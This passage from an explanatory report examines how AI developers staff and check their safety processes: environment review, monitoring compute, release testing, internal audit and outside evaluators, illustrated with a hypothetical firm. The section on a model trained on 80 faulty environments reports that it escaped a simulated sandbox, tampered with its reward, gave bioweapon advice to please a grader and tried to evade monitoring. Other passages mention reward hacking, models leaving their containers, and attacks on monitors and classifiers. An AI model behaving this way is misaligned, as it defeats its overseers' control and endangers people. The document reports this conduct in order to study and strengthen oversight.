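Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more accurate. Owners know best what a task is supposed to reward, but they also want their environment back in training, so someone else should make the final decision. Each week, Brackley has a second reviewer re-examine ten dismissed flags without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. This takes 20 of its 120 weekly hours, so the backlog grows by 50 a week instead of 40. A developer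 short of reviewers will be tempted to drop this check, even though hurried dismissals are most likely when reviewers are scarce.

After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. By the end of August, most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still excluded because there weren't enough reviewers to finish the manual reviews.

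### The model trained on 80 faulty environments

To study how training on faulty environments affects a model, Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real ones. Models had already reward-hacked some of these environments in actual training runs, and reviewers had found the others vulnerable to reward hacking. Anthropic then tested the variant in scenarios where another language model simulated every tool's responses, so the variant could not harm a real system.

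The variant broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated infrastructure inside and outside the company. It tampered with its own reward function, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making bioweapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The same model before this extra training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

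In September, Anthropic added a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with a task the model could not complete honestly. The model variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Anthropic made the break-in easy on purpose, to measure the models' willingness to attack rather than their skill.

The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is the most informative because the two versions differ only in the extra training. It is good evidence that learning to cheat on training tasks can make a model prone to doing much more harmful things to get a high score.

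It is much weaker evidence about the April freeze. Anthropic did not compare a model trained on the environments it had before the freeze with one trained on those it had afterwards. It also picked the 80 environments because they were faulty, whereas a normal training run mixes faulty environments with many sound ones and may have a much smaller effect. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had trained before the freeze, never attacked the simulated Hugging Face either. The clean results of later models therefore can't be credited to the freeze in particular, and may be due as much to the quality control Anthropic already had.

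Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse in these simulations than Anthropic's other recent models. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to leave their sandboxes more often than others. It also found another likely contributor: Mythos 5's final training left out some early environments meant to teach models to respect boundaries. Anthropic had dropped them partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake.

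Anthropic suspects that its environment review may have prevented more severe incidents, and that the remaining flaws in the environments may have contributed to the ones that occurred. The experiment gives managers a strong reason to count unreviewed environments as a safety risk when they set review budgets, but it doesn't show how many reviewers to hire.

### Borrowing 150 engineers

From April, Anthropic also redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining (the initial training on large collections of data) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

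Exit criteria are better than a return date because a date can arrive before the work is finished. They also make it harder for product managers to take their engineers back early. But Anthropic's August account does not list the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were.

A temporary transfer suits work that a company mostly has to do once. Anthropic used its security effort to retire old infrastructure, remove standing access to sensitive systems, and make internal services verify each other's identity. Maintaining such changes takes far less work than making them.

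When work recurs, however, borrowing engineers may clear a backlog only temporarily. Suppose Brackley wants to clear its 400 waiting environments in four weeks. Its own reviewers will leave another 160 unreviewed in that time, so the borrowed engineers must review 560. That takes 1,120 hours, or ten engineers working 28 hours a week each. If they then return to their old jobs and nothing else has changed, the backlog will reach 400 again in ten weeks.

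Brackley therefore adds a rule that the engineers may leave only when the regular reviewers have kept the backlog from growing for four weeks without help. To meet that condition, the engineers have to spend some of their time on the causes of the backlog, such as a template that keeps producing the same fault.

Adding people can't help with work that nobody has listed. Anthropic's effort in April missed evaluations, and a larger team working from the same list would probably have missed them too.

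Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards. Adler called the pauses at both companies a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. His call for predictability and verifiability also applies to staff transfers. An outsider can see that Anthropic moved 150 people once, but not what would make it do so again or how many stayed.

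### What monitoring costs in computing power

Automated monitors save reviewers' time but use computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model to produce output, though the figure varies substantially between workloads.

OpenAI reduces the computing power needed for monitoring by doing it in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning in full.

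False alarms can increase the computing power such a system needs. Suppose the low-compute detectors add 2% to the computing power a job uses, and a full investigation uses three times as much as the activity it examines. If the detectors pass on 6% of activity, monitoring adds 2% + 3 × 6% = 20%. If false alarms raise that share to 12%, it adds 38%. The developer then has the same choice as Brackley did with its flags. It can use more computing power, improve the detectors, or make them less sensitive and risk missing a real attack.

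The 20% is a share of the computing power used by the monitored work, not of OpenAI's total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose how much of its total goes to monitored work. If that work used 30% of the company's computing power, monitoring would take another 6% of the total, but if it used 5%, monitoring would take another 1%. A spokesperson said that the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

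Choosing a model that is easier to monitor can also require more computing power. In research on how well monitors can follow a model's chain of thought, OpenAI found that a smaller model can match a larger one that reasons briefly if it reasons for longer, and that the smaller model is then easier to monitor. But it needs more inference compute to reach the same result.

In August 2026, secure places to run models were also scarce. When OpenAI moved its paused Astra jobs to more secure environments, it put safety and alignment work first. This priority is more informative than a general statement that safety matters, because other research has to wait. OpenAI acknowledged that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

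### The 2023 pledge to superalignment

An earlier OpenAI promise was also for 20% of computing power, but of a different total. In July 2023, the company set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

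In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received this share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. These accounts come from people who had left or would not give their names. A public record of the compute the team received each quarter would have shown whether they were accurate.

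Even if fully honoured, the pledge could have meant less than it seemed to. It applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and developers' computing power was growing fast. If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 units and its total then doubles every year, those 20 units are 10% of the total in the second year, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. The pledge also did not specify how much the team would get each year, so managers could always promise the hardware for later.

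The monitoring rule of 2026 is harder to postpone than the 2023 pledge. The Superalignment team had to ask for hardware that other teams also wanted, whereas OpenAI now requires monitoring for certain runs, so the computing power for monitoring has to grow with the work it covers. But the rule does not guarantee computing power for long-term research on controlling more capable systems, which was the purpose of the pledge.

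### Time to test before a release

Testers with enough staff and hardware can still run out of time. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

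In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does speed up existing tests, but it helps less with finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Testers who have only a week are likely to miss capabilities that take two months to find, as some did in GPT-4.

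The same report described a concern that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were basically identical. That may have been true, but only a test of the final version could confirm it, and a developer short of time is likely to skip that test.

Frequent releases create another backlog. If Brackley finishes a model version every two weeks and its experts need three weeks to study each one, after 12 weeks they will have studied four of the six versions. The other two have to wait unless Brackley adds experts, shortens the studies or releases versions they haven't studied.

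Safety work has since delayed a major model. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its testing of Astra and slowed the model's development, Axios reported. This is a clear change from the reports of 2024 and 2025. But Astra was an exceptional case because it faced a possible Critical rating and a public incident had just occurred, so it is weak evidence of how long testers get before an ordinary release.

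Brackley settles the testing period before anyone sets a launch date. Its experts get three weeks to test the final version of each major model, and a change to the model restarts the three weeks. Only the chief safety officer can shorten the period, and she must record which tests Brackley will skip as a result.

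## Checking from inside whether the process works

Brackley now has tasks, owners, checks and reviewers, and its directors want to know whether any of this prevents harm. Managers can most easily report what people did, such as how many evaluations they ran and how many staff took the training. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) explains that such figures can mislead because an organisation can do a great deal of safety work without making its work much safer. Safety work means activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, while the safety of work is the outcome, which in Rae and Provan's field means that nobody gets injured.

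Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance. It may help to prevent injuries, but people also do it for other reasons. *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post that criticises the paper, lists its four kinds of safety work:

- social: affirming that the organisation values and achieves safety;
- demonstrated: proving this to outsiders;
- administrative: setting rules and following them;
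- physical: changing the work environment.

Closing a network route is the closest thing Brackley has to physical safety work, because it changes what a model can reach even if nobody changes their behaviour. A speech, a published report or a sign-off form helps only if it changes what people do.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the social, demonstrated and administrative kinds of safety work. They struggled to get physical changes through the organisation, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. They often could not state an objective for their own tasks. AI developers may differ from the workplaces in that study, but a manager can easily check for the same problem by asking the owner of each task what would go wrong if she stopped doing it.

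### Counting activity and measuring effect

A measure of activity counts what people did, which doesn't show whether the work had its intended effect. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company that started with 19,000 flaws and one that started with 200,000 could both report that number. A measure of effect would compare how long a skilled attacker needs to break in before and after the repairs.

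The two kinds of measure can even give opposite results. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's full ability, for example by giving it several attempts and keeping the best. A count of evaluations completed on time would miss the weak elicitation, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is. It would record the delay as a failure, although Anthropic said the extra days had improved the evaluations. Anthropic judged the risk from both lapses to be minimal, extended the interval to six months and began tracking the gaps in elicitation.

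### Twenty planted faults

Suppose Brackley has cleared its backlog and set four targets for its review of RL environments. The internal auditor then also tests the review by secretly putting 20 environments with known faults into the queue. She sets the launch system to keep them out of real training whatever the reviewers decide.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged environments reviewed within five days | 100% | 100% |
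| Reviewers who completed their training | 100% | 100% |
| Dismissed flags re-examined each week | 10 | 10 |
| Weekly reports sent to the head of research | 13 | 13 |
| Planted faults caught | At least 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The review meets every activity target but lets six faults through. The auditor traces each one and finds that the automated reviewer never flagged four of them, and that a person dismissed the flags on the other two. Responding to all six with more training would be a mistake, because the first four call for a better detector and the other two for a conversation with whoever dismissed the flags.

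Twenty trials are enough to show that the review falls short of its standard. If it caught 95% of such faults, it would miss six or more out of 20 in only about one test in 3,000. But 20 trials are too few to measure the shortfall precisely. The observed rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%, so the review may miss half of these faults or only one in eight.

Another 20 trials would also be too few to show whether a repair had worked. If the review caught 17 faults next quarter, that could easily be luck, since an improvement of three or more would happen about one time in five even if nothing had changed. Even if it caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be nearly 14%. To be 95% confident that the review catches at least 95% of faults, Brackley would have to plant 59 faults, and the review would have to catch them all.

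These calculations treat the trials as independent and the planted faults as typical of real ones. The auditor can only plant faults that somebody has thought of, so the true miss rate may be higher. She therefore takes half of the faults from environments that reviewers wrongly approved in earlier years and asks an engineer from outside the review team to invent the rest. She also includes 20 sound environments, because reviewers who rejected everything would catch every fault.

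### A proposal for internal audit

Brackley's auditor can run this test because she doesn't work for the people she is testing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could organise such work and sorts audits into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | What the audit cannot show |
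|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether safeguards block harmful output | Fast, as attackers find new methods | Whether someone could steal the model |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object, and what reaches the board | Slowest | Whether the technical controls work |

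Governance audits are the cheapest type of audit. Their main weakness is that a company's oversight can be orderly even when its controls don't work. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 breach but had left known flaws unpatched.

A chief audit executive runs internal audit and reports directly to the board. She proposes a plan, usually for the next 12 months, that lists what her team will audit and why, and the board approves it. Professional standards require her to reassess the risks behind the plan at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends at least once a quarter. Her team is separate from the product and safety teams.

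The auditors may be employees, outsiders or a mixture. Employees know how the work is done and can see secret material without taking it out of the company, but people outside the company may doubt that they judge its work impartially. An outside firm is quick to hire and looks more independent, but it understands the systems less well and may also sell consulting to the company it audits. Gomez and colleagues think a mixture is best, with an internal executive controlling the plan and bringing in specialists for particular audits. The main drawback is the need for coordination, because someone has to decide who is responsible for each finding.

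Auditors need four kinds of information: structural (organisation charts and policies), procedural (how controls are supposed to work), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, test results and sometimes the model itself). Without operational information, they can judge only whether a control is well designed, not whether staff use it. Technical information is the most dangerous to share, since a thief with a copy of the model could remove its safeguards. A developer can reduce this risk with isolated rooms, tiered access and short, monitored sessions. If the developer still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance.

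High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit of model tests could describe a model three releases old. They reserve annual audits mainly for governance and stable systems, and suggest more frequent ones for fast-changing risks or after a serious incident. A quick review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks. Automated auditing can run continuously, but someone then has to audit the automated system.

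The paper claims that the process would cover more than tests of a model alone, provide continuous oversight as the company changes, and give the board better information. It acknowledges the security risk, the doubts about independence and the burden on safety teams, who have to answer auditors' questions instead of doing safety work. The paper proposes a design but does not test it, so it offers no evidence that audited AI developers have fewer incidents.

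### Can auditors understand the work?

One objection is that auditors trained in finance or ordinary computer security could confirm that an evaluation took place but not whether it was any good, so they would produce more measures of activity. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and a developer that moves its own researchers into audit may have them judging controls they recently designed.

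Gomez and colleagues reply that the company can bring in outside specialists for the parts that need them. Many system audits, such as checks of access controls and logs, use skills that the computer security industry already has, and governance audits need little technical knowledge. Banks handle the conflict of interest by requiring a cooling-off period before people may audit their own former work.

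This answers the objection well for systems and governance, but only partly for models. The specialists are also scarce, and an audit executive who cannot follow their reasoning has to take their word for the result. Planted faults reduce this problem, because counting how many the reviewers caught takes almost no expertise. Writing good faults does take expertise, so Brackley's auditor hires an RL engineer for two weeks each quarter to do it.

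### Anthropic's public goals

Most published frameworks give internal audit no role, but Anthropic reports on itself in other ways. In October 2026, its Frontier Safety Roadmap listed dated goals for security, safeguards, policy and the monitoring of its own AI development. Anthropic (2026) hopes that announcing these goals will push departments to work together, and it logs each change. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive an unredacted version.

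Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments", and the company publicly grades itself against them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objects that the company promises to make good arguments for safety and then judges for itself whether they are good. The roadmap's record so far partly supports both views.

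| Goal | Why Anthropic counted it as met | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security projects (April 2026) | It chose two projects and began work | Activity |
| Study data retention (April 2026) | It wrote an internal report and sent it to leadership | Activity |
| Complete the first phase of the security projects (October 2026) | It built prototypes, and judged the goals "broadly achieved" | Mostly activity |
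| Build a red team better than outside bug hunters (October 2026) | It compared what the two had found | Effect, with limits |

Measuring activity is reasonable at the start of a project, because nobody can test a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. It becomes a problem if no measure of effect follows. After the data retention report, Anthropic began a major project to improve its practices but set no new goal with a deadline, because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. They may, but outsiders have no target by which to judge the project.

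In one security project, while building a way to check that outputs come from the right model, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic and caught one rare, harmless fault. The other project, a prototype of a highly secure research environment, left out matching physical security because Anthropic put other work first. Anthropic had also moved the deadline for both projects from May to September so that staff could work on broader security improvements.

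In October, Anthropic retired its alignment goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It also retired a check that looked for conflicts between a sample of its post-training data and rewards and Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. The company found that the check had caught nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later run again flagged nothing. The other reviews may have already removed the conflicts, or the check may have been bad at finding them. Planting 20 conflicting examples in the sample and counting how many the check caught would have helped to show which, but Anthropic's account of the decision gives no such detection rate.

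### Testing the red-teaming goal

Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and pays outsiders a bounty for finding jailbreaks, or ways past these blocks. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal red-teaming method that works at least as well as all its bounty participants together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

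The company completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

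This goal measures effect much better than a target such as "run 50 red-team exercises". Anthropic set the comparison eight months before the result, and a weak system could have failed it. But the goal measures how well Anthropic finds weaknesses, not how well the classifiers resist attack. If an automated system finds better jailbreaks than people did, the classifiers are weaker than the bounty results suggested, and they stay that way until someone repairs them. The natural next step is to measure how much longer the same system takes to get past the repaired classifiers.

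The result, 23 wins out of 24, is also narrower than it sounds. The comparison reuses the same eight questions for each generation of classifier, so it provides less independent evidence than 24 separate tests would. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison used only biological ones. Anthropic judged its own result and had no published scoring rule for "more substantial". It wanted the method partly to stay ahead of state-backed attackers, and beating bounty hunters does not show that the method can do this.

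Anthropic has removed the goal from the roadmap. It still promises to keep red-teaming its safeguards, but no longer specifies what result would count as passing. Because both classifiers and attacks keep changing, repeating the comparison every six months would be more useful than having passed it once.

### What a Risk Report contains

In a Risk Report, Anthropic uses such evidence to argue how dangerous its models are. The first, from February 2026, assessed catastrophic risks based on the models' capabilities and the protections in place. The company must also explain whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. Anthropic publishes a new report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August edition covered a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that nobody outside the company could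 use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to assess the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the faults Anthropic knows about. The report also evaluates the company's monitoring and describes its review before internal deployment. The limitations section includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken much of the other evidence. Setting out the claims separately makes it easier to disagree, because a critic can challenge one claim and see what depends on it.

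Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. If the gap let some requests go unchecked, sending a planted request through each route every week would probably have exposed it within days.

A Risk Report is what Rae and Provan call demonstrated safety work, but it can still have substance. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) began as a sceptic but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it could have withheld, though he made this conditional on Anthropic not leaving out the worst ones.

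Readers cannot check that condition from the report alone. In September 2026, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered when he asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. That number would come close to measuring effect, although it would include only the cases Anthropic had detected.

OpenAI does something similar for each model. Under its Preparedness Framework, staff send the Safety Advisory Group one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the company publishes a summary when it releases the model. Google DeepMind has published reports on how particular Gemini models performed under its framework. Reports on single models are more timely, but they are poorly suited to finding problems that affect several models, such as a classifier gap that lasts eleven months.

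### How staff report broken rules

Employees often know about a problem before an auditor does. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let them report suspected non-compliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned the officer. Anthropic promised to investigate these reports and correct any problems it confirmed. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its separate policy on such reports and on retaliation. It added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might break the rules, without accusing a colleague.

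OpenAI's framework also lets any employee report a suspected violation, and the company promises to track and investigate these reports. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named no office to receive such reports, although employees can use Google's general complaint channels.

People who report safety problems need protection from dismissal, from subtler penalties such as bad performance reviews, and from contracts that forbid criticism. Anthropic's version 2.2 ruled out non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. California's Senate Bill 53 prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for critical safety risks who report a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only some staff, and a lawsuit can take years. Anonymity may not help much either. If only three people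 at Brackley know that someone switched off a monitor, their manager can guess who reported it.

When directors receive no reports of safety problems, there may be none, but it may also be that nobody noticed them, that those who did were afraid to report them, or that each assumed a colleague had. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes break-ins that probably went unnoticed until the company searched its records. If so, no reporting channel could have given earlier warning of them.

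Brackley estimates how much silence is worth from ten past problems that it discovered by any means. Staff had noticed five of them beforehand and reported two, so the channel catches about 20%. Suppose the directors think there is a 30% chance that a serious breach occurred last quarter, and no report arrives. The chance is now

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

The lack of reports has barely changed the estimate. If the channel caught 90% of breaches, the lack of reports would have lowered the estimate to about 4%. The channel's true catch rate is probably below even 20%, because the ten problems leave out any that Brackley never found.

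After each incident, the auditor asks who noticed something and what stopped them from reporting it. Every quarter she also sends a few test reports through the reporting channel and times how long they take to reach someone who can stop a run. Last quarter, one sat for nine days in the mailbox of a manager who had left the company.

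## Letting outside evaluators examine the process

Brackley's auditor reports to the board, but Brackley still pays her, and she learned how its systems work from the people who built them. She may share an assumption that nobody at the company questions, such as that a certain sandbox has no internet access. When she finds something serious, the directors decide whether anyone outside hears about it. Both problems are less likely with an evaluator from another organisation, as long as the company lets them see enough and publish their findings.

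### What outsiders can find

In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Both companies have capable security staff, but people who design a monitor tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind at the time. An outsider doesn't know which attacks those were, and so may try different ones. Neither exercise can show how many weaknesses remain.

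Outside evaluators who work with several developers can also notice when one lacks a safeguard that its rivals treat as routine. Their requests for documents can lead a developer to discover problems itself, as when Anthropic found the fourth of its break-ins while collecting material for METR.

Outside evaluation depends heavily on whether staff can talk freely, because they may be the only ones who know which logs have gaps and which tests colleagues privately distrust. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to a Reuters report that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

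### Testing a model, reviewing an argument and auditing compliance

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of evaluation. Suppose an AI developer, Brackley, requires testers to try to break out of every type of sandbox each quarter. An outsider who tests the model puts it in a sandbox and sees whether it escapes. One who reviews Brackley's risk assessment considers whether a few failed escape attempts justify the claim that the risk is acceptable. One who audits compliance checks whether the tests took place every quarter, in every type of sandbox. The compliance audit doesn't establish whether the sandboxes are secure, because Brackley could pass with tests that are too easy or fail because one test of a secure sandbox was late.

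Most outside work so far has tested models for particular dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists, among others, SecureBio testing for biological risks, Pattern Labs for cyberattacks and Apollo Research for covert and deceptive behaviour. Such tests apply only to the version the tester received. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement about GPT-4 that ARC, METR's parent organisation, would need to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities.

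METR has since moved towards reviewing arguments. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, pointed out that Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide how capable the model was, and its risk conclusion depended on that decision. Testing the model would not have revealed this weakness, because the weakness lay in how Anthropic had connected its evidence to its conclusion. METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

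A compliance audit checks records of what people did against a written standard. The auditor doesn't have to judge the standard itself, which makes the audit easier to repeat and its result harder to dispute. But a developer can pass the audit even if following the standard doesn't achieve its stated goals.

### Anthropic's four conditions

Anthropic says that an outside evaluator of frontier models must meet four conditions, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe:

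- **Expertise.** The evaluator can assess what a model is able to do and can tell when an evaluation has gone wrong, for example because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims.
- **Independence.** The evaluator holds no stake in the company and does not depend on it for money or operations.
- **Access.** The evaluator sees how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, as well as the models themselves.
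- **Freedom to publish.** The evaluator can report its observations without prior restriction.

The conditions are sensible, but they conflict with each other. Few people understand frontier models well without having worked at or with a developer, so experts tend to be less independent. The more confidential information an evaluator sees, the more of its findings the developer will want to keep unpublished. The European Code of Practice also leaves room for disagreement about access, because it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice.

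### Three levels of access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a system with three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic may require redactions |
| Third | Roughly what an employee working on risk would see | Much as at the second level |

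SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Being embedded lets these evaluators follow up on surprising remarks they hear in conversation, while a visiting tester has to know in advance what to request.

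The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Excluding architecture is most likely to matter for safety, since a design change could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. METR also keeps the team apart from its other staff, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six see.

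Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the content. This rule protects an evaluator's conclusion better than its evidence. Brackley could use a veto to bury a finding that its monitoring is weak, but if it can only redact, readers still learn about the weakness, though perhaps not how the evaluator knows.

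Anthropic seems to have reached these terms only after some argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. Yet on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, published in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones while the two sides got used to each other.

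### What OpenAI and other developers have done

OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators, and the October attack on its monitoring shows that it lets outsiders examine a safeguard from within. But that attack was three weeks of work by two people, a much smaller arrangement than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. METR has a stronger right at Anthropic, where it can say whether a redaction was justified.

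Reuters also saw a type of contract, already in use by AI developers, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A public promise of editorial independence means little if the contract contains that clause, so anyone judging such an arrangement should ask to see its publication terms.

METR has tried a different design, in which one report covers several companies. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the report as a whole. But any of them could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The most serious weakness is that companies could leave silently, because the company with the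 worst findings has the strongest reason to leave, and readers would not know it had taken part.

### METR's review of research automation at Anthropic

The most informative test of outside review so far concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps to build the next one. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely. In its August Risk Report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

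METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration under way at the time.

METR had access to much more than the published text. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it interviewed employees, studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and read a private version of the Risk Report. It reported the wider findings in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

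The companion study estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. One main piece of evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

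Weaker evidence comes from informal polls and interviews, in which employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were right, it would be odd for overall progress to have only doubled, unless most of the extra work contributed little or something else was holding research back. METR looked for bottlenecks that would take effect within a year and found no convincing evidence of significant ones, but it warned that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some.

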